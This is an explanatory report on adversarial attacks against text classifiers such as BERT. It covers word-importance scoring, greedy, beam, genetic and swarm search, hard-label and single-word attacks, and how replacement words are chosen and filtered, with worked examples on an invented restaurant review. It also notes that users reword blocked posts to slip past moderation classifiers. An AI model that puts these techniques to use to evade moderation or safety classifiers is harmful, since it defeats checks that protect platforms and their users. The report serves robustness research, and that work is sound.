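# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers at the level of words, sentences, paragraphs and discourse

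## What an attack on a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Mail services use classifiers to flag spam, companies to sort reviews into positive and negative, and social media platforms to find posts that break the rules. An adversarial attack alters a text so that the program changes its label while a human reader would not. The program under attack is called the victim classifier.

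Some attackers are users who reword a blocked post to get it past the classifier, as Rusert (2025) describes in *RedHerring Attack*. Researchers use the same attacks to test how robust a classifier is. The idea came to text from image recognition. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, credit Jia and Liang (2017) with the first such work on neural networks for text.

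### From words to a label

Take an invented restaurant review:

> We booked a table for eight. The waiter was slow and the soup came cold. Then the manager apologised and replaced it. The main course was wonderful. We will go back.

Suppose a sentiment classifier scores this text 0.82 for "positive" and 0.18 for "negative". It computes those two scores in a series of steps.

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. BERT, the language model that many classifiers are built on, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, according to *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021). Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The layers of the network adjust each vector based on the others, so "cold" gets different numbers next to "soup" than next to "beer".

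BERT acquired this ability as a masked language model, by learning to predict a hidden word in the middle of a text from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). To turn the model into a classifier, developers train it further on texts with known labels.

At the front of every text BERT places a special marker token. The marker's final vector, h, stands for the text as a whole, and a small output layer turns it into a list of probabilities p, one for each label:

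p = softmax(tanh(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ contain more numbers learned in training. Together they produce one raw score s for each label, and the softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Raw scores of 1.2 for "positive" and −0.3 for "negative" would give the restaurant review its 0.82 probability of being positive. To change the label, an attack has to close that gap of 1.5, which it can do with any words that shift the scores enough.

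Input length is also limited. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the software usually cuts off the rest. ModernBERT, a newer model introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), accepts 8,192. The restaurant review has 31 words and fits easily into either. In a longer text, an edit beyond the cut-off cannot affect the label, and a classifier that receives only the opening of a story cannot respond to how it ends.

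*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that, for jobs with a fixed list of labels, fine-tuned encoders, the family that includes BERT, still matched or beat prompted large language models in accuracy at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Many published attack results concern networks older than BERT, chiefly the LSTM, which processes a text word by word and carries a memory forward, and the CNN, which looks for short local patterns. These results do not automatically hold for BERT.

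### The formal definition

Write f for the victim classifier, x for the original text, y for its correct label and x′ for the altered text. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

- f(x) = y,
- f(x′) ≠ y, and
- human readers still assign y to x′.

An attack counts as successful only if the classifier labelled the original text correctly, since otherwise the attack didn't cause the error. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "sports" for an article about business. With only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label.

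Most of the difficulty comes from label preservation, the condition that concerns human judgment. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues define it using an ideal classifier, which would still give x′ the label y. Nobody has such a classifier, so people have to judge whether the label still holds. Because people are slow and expensive, software usually replaces them.

Preserving the label is also different from preserving the meaning. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an attack called A2T alters a news item about a bill on space tourism so that the Senate passes the bill on Thursday instead of Wednesday. The item is now wrong about the day, but its correct topic label is the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example of the reverse,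 in which a classifier separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes its correct label. Most attacks still try to preserve meaning, on the reasonable assumption that doing so will also preserve the label when the task is to classify sentiment or topic.

### Why text differs from images

An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can shift each number very slightly. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers, computes the change η to the image as

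η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here J is the loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on the correct label. Its gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. The attacker picks ε, the size of the step. If ε is small enough, nobody notices the change, and the correct label stays the same.

Words do not allow such small steps, because no word lies two per cent of the way from "slow" to "prompt". An attacker can add η to the vector for "slow", but the result will generally match no word in the vocabulary, and the nearest real word may be a poor substitute. A viewer can miss a changed pixel, but Morris and colleagues observe that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable, so "imperceptible" has no clear meaning for language.

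Worse, one word can reverse a text's meaning. If an attacker inserts "not" into the last sentence of the review, it reads "We will not go back." A classifier that now answers "negative" may well be right, in which case the attack has failed because the review's meaning has changed. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of a model that links images with text, treats the choice of permissible changes as a major difficulty for research on text, since what has to stay the same depends on the task.

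### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a software library that rebuilds 16 published attacks out of four kinds of component:

- a goal, which settles when the attack has succeeded, such as any wrong label;
- a transformation, which generates the allowed changes, such as swapping a word for a neighbour in a thesaurus;
- a set of constraints, tests that every altered text must pass, such as a minimum similarity to the original;
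- a search method, which decides what to try and in what order.

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, illustrates these parts. Its goal is to make the classifier output any wrong label. Its transformation replaces a word with one that is nearby in a vector space, which other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Its constraints require the new word to be close enough to the old one and the same part of speech, and the whole text to stay close to the original on an automatic measure of sentence similarity. Its search ranks words by their influence on the prediction and tries replacing the most influential first. Against a BERT sentiment classifier, TextFooler changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and the output went from 99% positive to 100% negative.

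*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as the set of altered texts that the transformation can generate and that satisfy every constraint. This set grows quickly with the number of words that can be replaced. If ten of the 31 words in the restaurant review have five permitted replacements each, and each of the ten may also stay as it is, there are 6¹⁰ versions of the review, about 60 million. Hardly any attacker can submit them all to the victim classifier, so attackers need a search method.

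Morris and colleagues illustrate several kinds of constraint with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates a constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" violates one on grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" satisfies both constraints, but a reader would suspect tampering. Another kind of constraint limits the number of characters that may differ. The constraints an attack needs depend on its purpose. A plagiarised essay has to be grammatical and unsuspicious, whereas readers of an illegally shared document may know that someone has altered it and not care.

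Keeping the parts of an attack separate helps avoid mistaking looser constraints for a better search. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but it also set a looser threshold for how similar a replacement word must be, 0.5 against 0.75. When Morris and colleagues imposed the same constraints on both, GeneticAttack's search performed better.

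### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute gradients to estimate, in one pass, how much each possible replacement would raise the loss. The estimate is approximate because it assumes the loss changes linearly near the original text. HotFlip is a white-box attack, which *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes as the one that introduced gradient-based edits of characters and words.

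An attacker without the parameters has to learn from queries, each of which submits one text to the victim classifier. In a score-based attack, each query returns probabilities. The attacker might delete "wonderful" from the restaurant review and see the probability of "positive" fall from 0.82 to 0.61, then delete "main" instead and see it fall only to 0.81 (0.61 and 0.81 are invented figures). The attacker would then focus on "wonderful". In a hard-label attack, each query returns only the label, which is "positive" both times, so the attacker learns only that neither deletion was enough to change it.

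An attacker who cannot query the victim must rely on transfer, which means building or borrowing another classifier, crafting adversarial examples against it, and hoping they also work on the victim. An attacker who can collect labels from the victim can train a substitute classifier to imitate them, then mount a white-box attack on the substitute. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues trace this method to work on images by Papernot and colleagues.

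Papers name these situations inconsistently. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses "grey-box" for access to probabilities. Rusert uses "black-box" for the same access, and *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses "black-box" for both score-based and hard-label attacks. A claim that a black-box attack succeeded is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the queries returned.

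Papers commonly measure an attack's success in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose label the attack changes. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, an LSTM labelled 77.3% of film-review sentences correctly before any attack and 2.2% under TextFooler, which works out to a success rate of about 97%. Both measures have pitfalls, which this report covers in its discussion of how attacks are scored.

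### The levels of an attack

Attacks also differ in how much text they change at once. A word-level attack replaces, inserts or deletes single words. A phrase-level attack rearranges groups of words within a sentence, and a sentence-level attack paraphrases the whole sentence. A paragraph-level attack adds sentences to a passage or rewrites several of them together. A discourse-level attack changes the order in which a text presents its events, or the links of cause, contrast and time between its sentences. Character edits, such as typos and look-alike letters, are a separate kind of attack, and a spell-checker catches many of them.

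Surveys define these levels differently, and they usually include none above the sentence. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, count any manipulation of a group of words as sentence-level. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) uses the term mainly for inserting new sentences, while *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) also includes deleting and paraphrasing them. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) extends the term to paraphrasing entire passages. Reordering is the least settled case. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, treat shuffling consecutive words as a word-level operation, while *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) classifies reordering phrases as sentence-level.

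Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, object to sorting attacks by size of unit because a trivial modification can move an attack from one category to another. They sort attacks by their components instead. This works well for the attacks they cover, which all edit individual tokens. It is less useful for attacks that move whole passages, because the threat to label preservation changes with the level. A bad reordering can spoil the story, whereas a bad synonym spoils only one word.

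Here is one change to the restaurant review at each level.

| Level | Change |
|---|---|
| Word | "The main course was superb." ("superb" replaces "wonderful") |
| Phrase | "The soup came cold and the waiter was slow." (the two halves trade places) |
| Sentence | "We could not have asked for a better main course." (a paraphrase of the fourth sentence) |
| Paragraph | "The restaurant is opposite the station." (a new sentence after the first) |
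| Discourse | "We will go back." (now the opening sentence, with the rest of the visit told afterwards) |

A human reader would call all five versions of the review positive. The discourse edit changes only the order in which the review describes events. If the cold soup had actually arrived after the manager's apology, the restaurant would have failed again after apologising, and some readers would reasonably call that review negative.

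## Choosing which words to change

An attacker who has a list of permitted replacements for every word of a text must still decide which words to replace, and in what combination. Most word-level attacks score each word by how much it affects the classifier's output, then search through combinations of replacements, usually starting with the highest-scoring words.

### Scoring the words

The simplest importance score is the fall in the probability of the correct label when a word disappears:

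Sᵢ = p(y | x) − p(y | x without wᵢ)

To score a word, some attacks delete it and others replace it with a mask marker so that the sentence keeps its length. Both methods take one query per word, so scoring the 31 words of the restaurant review takes 32 queries, including one for the original text.

This score measures how heavily the classifier relies on a word. It does not show whether any of the available replacements will do damage. The classifier may rely on "wonderful" and still treat every synonym of "wonderful" as just as positive. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), an attack by Ren and colleagues from 2019, takes both considerations into account. It tries every synonym of a word and, as *Semantic Stealth* (2024) explains, keeps the one that shifts the classifier's probability the most. It then computes

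Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ,

where ΔPᵢ is the drop in probability that the best synonym of wᵢ achieves. The softmax turns the importance scores of all the words into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS replaces words in descending order of H until the label changes.

The table shows the calculation for four words of the restaurant review, which the classifier scores 0.82 for "positive". All the figures are invented. The table gives exp(S) instead of the full softmax because the softmax divides every word's value by the same total, which does not change their order.

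| Word | Probability without it | S | exp(S) | Best synonym | Probability with synonym | ΔP | exp(S) × ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.61 | 0.21 | 1.23 | superb | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| apologised | 0.72 | 0.10 | 1.11 | atoned | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| replaced | 0.77 | 0.05 | 1.05 | substituted | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| main | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.01 | chief | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

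An attack that ranks words by deletion starts with "wonderful", where it can achieve a drop of at most 0.06, while PWWS starts with "apologised". The softmax has little effect here. "Wonderful" is 21 times as important as "main" by deletion, but its weight in the exp(S) column is only 1.22 times as large. PWWS's order therefore depends almost entirely on how large a drop each word's synonyms can produce. To find this out, it has to query every synonym of every word before it makes its first change.

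*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared PWWS with an attack that replaces random words with random synonyms. On two sets of film reviews, PWWS lowered the classifiers' accuracy more in most comparisons, though the random attack also lowered it noticeably.

LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, provides a more elaborate score. It submits hundreds of variants of a text with different words missing to the classifier and fits a linear model to the results, which gives every word a weight. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* tested LIME against plain masking and found that the extra queries did not reliably improve the attack. Against a BERT classifier that detects rumours, the attack succeeded on 70% of texts with LIME and 90% with masking, although LIME used almost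 three times as many queries (about 16,300 per text against 5,900). On a fact-checking task, both versions always succeeded, and LIME's adversarial examples were slightly closer to the original texts.

A white-box attacker can avoid most of these queries. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, represent each word as a vector with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Replacing word a with word b at position i takes away one 1 and adds another, so to a first approximation the loss J changes by

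ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾.

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the derivatives needed to estimate the effect of every possible word swap. For a restaurant review with 31 word positions and a vocabulary of 30,000, testing each swap directly would take about 930,000 queries. The estimate is least reliable when the original word and its replacement are far apart in the embedding space.

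HotFlip was very effective when it changed single characters, but not when it changed whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required a replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech, and they excluded function words and other forms of the same word. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changes, 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one of them, a hostile reviewer writes that "Enigma" is a good name for such an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" flips the label.

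### Searching for a combination

With n replaceable words and k candidates for each, an attacker can produce (k + 1)ⁿ texts. Limiting the number of changes greatly reduces the number of texts to search. The restaurant review, with ten words and five candidates for each, has roughly 60 million versions, but only 16,176 of them change three words or fewer. For long texts, even the limited set is too large to try in full. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proves that finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Practical attacks therefore look for a good combination, which may not be the best one.

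**Greedy search** makes the best single change available, then the best change to the resulting text, and so on until the label flips. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack by Kuleshov and colleagues that works this way. At each step, it tries the synonyms of every word and picks the one that lowers the probability of the correct label the most. With ten replaceable words and five candidates each, the first step takes 50 queries and the second takes 45. TextFooler and PWWS use a version that needs fewer queries. They rank the words once and work down the list without re-ranking after each change.

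Greedy search can miss replacements that work well only together. Suppose the classifier responds to changes in the restaurant review as follows (again with invented figures).

| Replacements | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| atoned | 0.68 |
| substituted | 0.73 |
| superb | 0.76 |
| atoned, substituted | 0.62 |
| atoned, superb | 0.60 |
| substituted, superb | 0.47 |

Greedy search picks "atoned" first because it is the best single change. The best second choice is "superb", but the review still scores 0.60, which is positive, so the search has to alter a third word. It misses the pair that flips the label because that pair does not include "atoned".

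**Beam search** guards against this by keeping several partial solutions. With a beam of two, it keeps both the "atoned" text and the "substituted" text after the first step, extends each, and finds the pair at 0.47. BeamAttack extends each text it has kept with a fixed number of candidates for the next word in the ranking, queries the classifier with all the results, and keeps only the best. In the extended version that *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems* tests, BeamAttack may also delete the word or leave it unchanged. It continues until it has several successful texts, then returns the one closest in meaning to the original according to an automatic measure.

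Widening the beam quickly increases the number of queries. On 30 texts from a propaganda-detection task, with RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) as the victim, a beam of 10 succeeded on 93% of texts at about 530 queries each. A beam of 20 succeeded on all of them at about 1,330 queries. A beam of 100 needed 16,500 queries and could improve only the quality of the text, raising the automatic similarity score from 0.56 to 0.63. The number of candidates per word grew along with the beam, so the figures reflect both changes. A wide search also does not produce good text by itself. Human judges in a shared task found that only 7% of a sample of BeamAttack's texts had kept their meaning.

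**A genetic algorithm** keeps a population of altered texts and makes new ones by changing and combining them. Wang and colleagues describe the two operations, mutation and crossover, in the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Mutation picks a word at random and replaces it with the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label, provided the synonym fits the surrounding words. Crossover builds a new text by taking the word at each position from one of two parents. If one parent contains "atoned" and "superb" and the other contains "substituted", a child can inherit "superb" and "substituted", the pair that greedy search missed. Texts that are closer to flipping the label are more likely to be selected as parents. The cycle repeats until one of the texts fools the classifier.

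**Particle swarm search** also moves a population of altered texts through the search space, but it doesn't combine parents to produce children. The search records the best version so far of each text, or particle. In each round, it may copy replacements into a particle from that version or from the best text found by any particle. Occasional random changes keep the swarm from settling on one text too early. Zang and colleagues introduced a swarm attack on text in 2020. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) reports that the attack succeeded on every film review tested, using an average of 104,624 queries per review.

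*Searching for a Search Method* ran these search methods on the same search space, so that differences in constraints would not affect the comparison, and also compared them at equal query budgets. The tasks were sentiment classification and textual entailment, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The paper recommends greedy search with a word ranking when time is short or the texts are long, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise. Ranking suits long texts because it takes one pass over the text, whereas full greedy search goes over every word again after every change.

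GAversary, the genetic attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), illustrates why such controls are necessary. It stores each altered text as a short list of positions and new words. To mutate a text, it picks a word at random, looks for replacements that fit the four words on either side, and keeps the one that changes the prediction most. The paper compares it with BAE, which gets its candidates from a masked language model, and A2T, which ranks words by gradient. These are the results for BERT on single sentences from film reviews.

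| | Before attack | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| Words changed | – | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Queries | – | 63 | 18 | 133 |

On news articles, which are about twice as long, the gap was much smaller. GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, and BAE reduced it to 81.6%. GAversary does not restrict part of speech or similarity to the original text, and it changes far more words than the other attacks. Some of its advantage must come from this lack of restrictions, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the contribution of the genetic search. The paper gives the population size as 60 in the description of the method but 20 in the list of settings.

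### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search does well in practice for something so simple. Lei and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on diminishing returns. Let f(A) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only the words in a set A. Adding a word to A never lowers f, because the attacker can leave that word alone. The function f is submodular if a word always adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it:

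f(A ∪ {w}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {w}) − f(B), for every A ⊆ B and every w outside B.

If this holds, a classical result shows that greedy search closes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the gap between the original score and the best score possible with m word changes. At each step, adding all m changes from the best attack would close the whole remaining gap, so by diminishing returns at least one of them, added alone, closes at least 1/m of it. Greedy search picks a change at least that good. After m steps, the fraction of the original gap that remains is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

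That may or may not be enough to change a label. Suppose the restaurant review starts at 0.18 for "negative" and the best three replacements would raise it to 0.70. Greedy search is certain to reach at least 0.51, just enough to flip the label. If the best three would reach only 0.60, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 0.45, and the review might stay positive even though a successful attack exists.

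The beam-search example above also violates submodularity, which requires that a word change add no more to the score after other changes than it would alone. "Superb" adds 0.06 to the score for "negative" when it is the only change, but 0.26 once "substituted" is in place.

Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two heavily simplified kinds of network. The first is a CNN without the final softmax. Its word windows must not overlap, its output weights must not be negative, and the attacker may use only replacements that raise the response of every filter. The second is a recurrent network, simpler than an LSTM, whose memory is a single number. Its weights on that memory and on the output must be positive, and its activation function must never fall and must flatten out as it rises. The LSTM in their experiments had 512 memory units, and the theorems don't cover BERT, so for current classifiers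 the 63% figure is at best a reason to expect greedy search to do reasonably well.

Lei and colleagues improve greedy search in a different way. Their attack uses the gradient to pick the five words to which the classifier is most sensitive, then tests combinations of replacements for them. Against a CNN that detects fake news, the attack succeeded on 45.4% of articles when it could change up to 20% of the words. Ordinary greedy search succeeded on 28.4% and took almost five times as long, while an attack that relied on the gradient alone succeeded on 12.8%. Part of this lead may be specific to the experiment, because the CNN randomly switched off 5% of its units while making predictions. Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise could obscure the small effect of a single replacement, which ordinary greedy search relies on.

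### Attacks that see only the label

The methods so far require the attacker to see a probability or a gradient. A hard-label attacker sees only the predicted label, and so has no direct way to rank the words.

Hard-label attacks deal with this by working backwards. The attacker replaces many words at once, more or less at random, until the label changes. In the restaurant review, this might take twelve replacements and leave a clumsy text that the classifier labels negative. The attacker then puts one original word back and queries again. If the label is still "negative", the original word stays, but if it returns to "positive", the attacker restores the replacement. The attacker then repeats the test with another word. The text becomes more like the original but stays misclassified after each test, so the attacker can stop at any point with a working adversarial text.

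TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack all begin from a heavily altered text. HQA-Attack restores as many original words as it can, then looks for closer synonyms for the words that still differ. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack treat the change as a movement in the space of word vectors and estimate which direction leads back towards the original without crossing the classifier's decision boundary. The result depends on the starting point, so a random start that relies on "atoned" may lead to a worse final text than one that relies on "superb" and "substituted".

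### Changing a single word

Many successful attacks change only one word. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that 49% of TextFooler's adversarial examples against BERT on film reviews, and 17% on news articles, differed from the original by one word. The same words also recurred across examples. Inserting "online", for instance, made the classifier label several business stories as technology.

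They turned this into two measures. The flip capability κ(w) of a word w is the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces one of their words, at whichever position works best. The robustness ρ of a classifier f is the share of all pairs of a text and a word in which no position works. The two are directly related:

ρ(f) = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w),

where the sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary V.

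Computing κ exactly requires trying every word at every position in every text. For BERT, this took 197 hours on a graphics processor for the news data and 115 hours for the film reviews. The values of ρ were 90.9% and 83.8%, so an average word can flip about 9% of the news articles and 16% of the reviews. The most powerful 0.1% of words can flip 39% of the articles and 49% of the reviews.

Because κ counts every change of label, including justified ones, these values need careful reading. If "terrible" replaces "wonderful" in the restaurant review, a good classifier should change its label. A ρ of 100% is therefore undesirable in a sentiment classifier, since it would mean that no single-word substitution could ever change the label.

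To avoid the full computation, Xu and colleagues mask each position of a text in turn and use the gradient there to estimate how every word in the vocabulary would perform. They then verify only the most promising words. Their attack, SP-Attack, tries the 50 words with the highest κ at different positions in a text. From the versions that fool the classifier, it picks the one that is most fluent and most similar to the original. The table below compares SP-Attack with TextFooler and CLARE, an attack that can also insert and merge words. The last column gives the share of adversarial examples that human annotators judged to have kept their original label.

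| Texts | Attack | Success rate against BERT | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | TextFooler | 65.2% | 80% |
| News | CLARE | 84.4% | 82% |
| News | SP-Attack | 82.7% | 87% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 72.4% | 69% |
| Film reviews | CLARE | 90.0% | 83% |
| Film reviews | SP-Attack | 93.5% | 93% |

SP-Attack matches or beats attacks that can change any number of words, and its texts keep their true labels more often. However, it needs the classifier's gradients to find its 50 words. Xu and colleagues imagine an insider who computes the list and gives it to people without access to the gradients.

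The choice of permitted replacements can affect an attack's success far more than the search method does. HotFlip and SP-Attack were both tested on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews. HotFlip found adversarial examples for 2% of them with one or two changes, and SP-Attack for 82% with one. The classifiers differed (a CNN for HotFlip, BERT for SP-Attack), but the larger difference was in which replacements were allowed. HotFlip accepted only close synonyms of the word it replaced. SP-Attack can put any of its 50 words anywhere, as long as the whole sentence stays similar enough to the original on an automatic measure.

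### Reducing the number of queries

Every query takes time, and an account that submits hundreds of slightly different texts is likely to attract attention. Enhos and colleagues therefore did most of the work before the attack itself. They took 200 frequent words from a collection of IMDb film reviews and, for each word, repeatedly attacked 100 reviews that contained it with a modified TextFooler. They added each replacement that helped to flip a label to a dictionary and scored it by how much it lowered the classifier's confidence, how heavily LIME weighted it, how often it succeeded, and how much it changed the meaning of the text.

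The attack itself starts with one query to get the label of the original text. The attacker then applies the best replacements from the dictionary, one after another, until the label flips or 30 have been tried. Finally, the attacker restores each original word in turn and keeps it if the label stays wrong, much as a hard-label attack does.

Positive and negative reviews need separate dictionaries because the replacements hardly ever work in reverse. Changing "brilliant" to "brainy" can make the classifier label a positive review negative, but the reverse swap does not reliably make it label a negative review positive. "Brainy" is rare in film reviews, so the classifier was trained on few examples of it, and few negative reviews contain the word to be replaced.

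Enhos and colleagues ran their attack and eight others against the same BERT classifier on IMDb reviews. Six of the results appear below. E2A, the closest competitor, also learns in advance which words matter but does not rank their replacements.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 8.1% | 104,624 |
| PWWS | 97.4% | 7.4% | 1,439 |
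| BERT-Attack | 99.6% | 4.2% | 787 |
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 14.1% | 107 |
| E2A | 99.4% | 4.1% | 39 |
| Dictionary attack | 99.7% | 5.4% | 27 |

Almost every attack in the table succeeds almost every time, but the work they require varies by a factor of nearly 4,000. The attacks also draw on different lists of synonyms, so the table compares whole attacks rather than search methods alone.

The average of 27 queries excludes those used in preparation. It was also measured after the dictionary had been adjusted using 2,000 further attacks on reviews from the test set; without that adjustment, the average is 29. Building a dictionary is very useful to an attacker who has thousands of reviews to alter, but not to one who wants to fool the classifier only once. The preparation does not have to involve the victim. With a dictionary built on a similar classifier and the same 2,000 adjustments, the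 attack needed 30 queries and succeeded on 99.3% of reviews.

Five English teachers read 100 of the altered texts and, on average, gave about 96 of them the original label. They rated the similarity to the original at 3.6 out of 5 and often called the sentences clunky or unnatural. Enhos and colleagues tested the attack only on English film reviews with two labels. They found that the best replacements for a given word differ between BERT, a CNN and a recurrent network, so a dictionary that works against one kind of classifier may need rebuilding for another.

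## Finding replacement words

A good set of replacements for "slow" in "The waiter was slow" includes "sluggish" but not "fast" or "rude". Nobody can write such lists by hand for every word in every context, so attackers take candidates from dictionaries, word vectors or language models and then filter out the bad ones.

### Where candidates come from

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. A WordNet lookup ignores the surrounding text, so the candidates are often synonyms for the wrong sense. "Slow" can also mean stupid or boring, so "dense" and "tedious" become candidates in the waiter example. Roth and colleagues note that some attacks add constraints to deal with this, but with little success.

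HowNet describes meanings with sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. According to *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), the paper that introduced Zang and colleagues' particle swarm attack, HowNet labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes. Each sense of a word has its own labels, and the swarm attack treats two words as interchangeable if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. But 2,000 sememes make only coarse distinctions, so two words from the same category can share their labels and still differ in meaning. For example, "slow" and "gradual" might share labels, but only "slow" can describe a waiter.

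Word vectors offer a third source. The attacker looks for words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the original word's, usually measured by the cosine

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Ordinary word vectors such as GloVe reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. People write "slow service" and "fast service", so "fast" lands close to "slow". Counter-fitting, the adjustment behind TextFooler's vectors, moves antonyms and merely related words away from each other. It cannot separate the senses of a word, however, because each word still has only one vector. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced TextFooler, give the example of a man who "shows" ransom money to another. TextFooler changed "shows" to "testify",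 which is a synonym only in the sense of showing that something is true.

A masked language model uses the context to suggest replacements. To replace "slow" in "The waiter was slow", the attacker hides the word and has the model fill the gap. The suggestions are usually grammatical, and Roth and colleagues add that they are seldom rare words, which readers tend to find suspicious. But the model's input doesn't include the hidden word, so the model may suggest its opposite. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "the food was good", where the model may predict "bad" in place of "good".

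An attacker can give a large language model the whole sentence and ask for synonyms of one word, so the model has both the original word and its context. Its errors are typically subtler, such as a synonym with a different tone, but it may also return text that is not a list of words.

The table shows plausible candidates for "slow" from each source. They are illustrations of typical errors, not output from the actual tools.

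| Source | Good candidates | Bad candidates | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | sluggish | dense, tedious | Wrong sense |
| HowNet | unhurried | gradual | Same category, different meaning |
| Ordinary word vectors | sluggish | fast, steady | Opposite or merely related |
| Counter-fitted vectors | sluggish, unhurried | dull, slowly | Wrong sense or wrong grammar |
| Masked language model | late | friendly, rude, quick | Fits the gap but changes the meaning |
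| Large language model | sluggish, unhurried | leisurely | Sounds like praise |

Even a few bad candidates can do a lot of harm, because the search selects whichever candidate lowers the probability of "positive" the most. "The waiter was rude" will probably lower it more than "The waiter was sluggish", so the attack picks "rude". The review now describes a worse evening, so the lower probability is partly justified.

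### Filtering the candidates

The simplest filter requires the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one. If the old word is an adjective, the filter removes "slowly" but keeps "fast" and "rude".

The second filter requires a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the original word and the candidate. With counter-fitted vectors, it should remove "fast", "friendly" and "rude". Attacks that get their candidates from a masked language model can also use this filter to compare each candidate with the original word, which masking hid from the model.

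The third filter uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector. The attacker encodes the original and the altered text and rejects the change if the cosine similarity between the two vectors is too low. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a comment says that some animated faces are "very expressive". TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the filter and with "diction" when it didn't.

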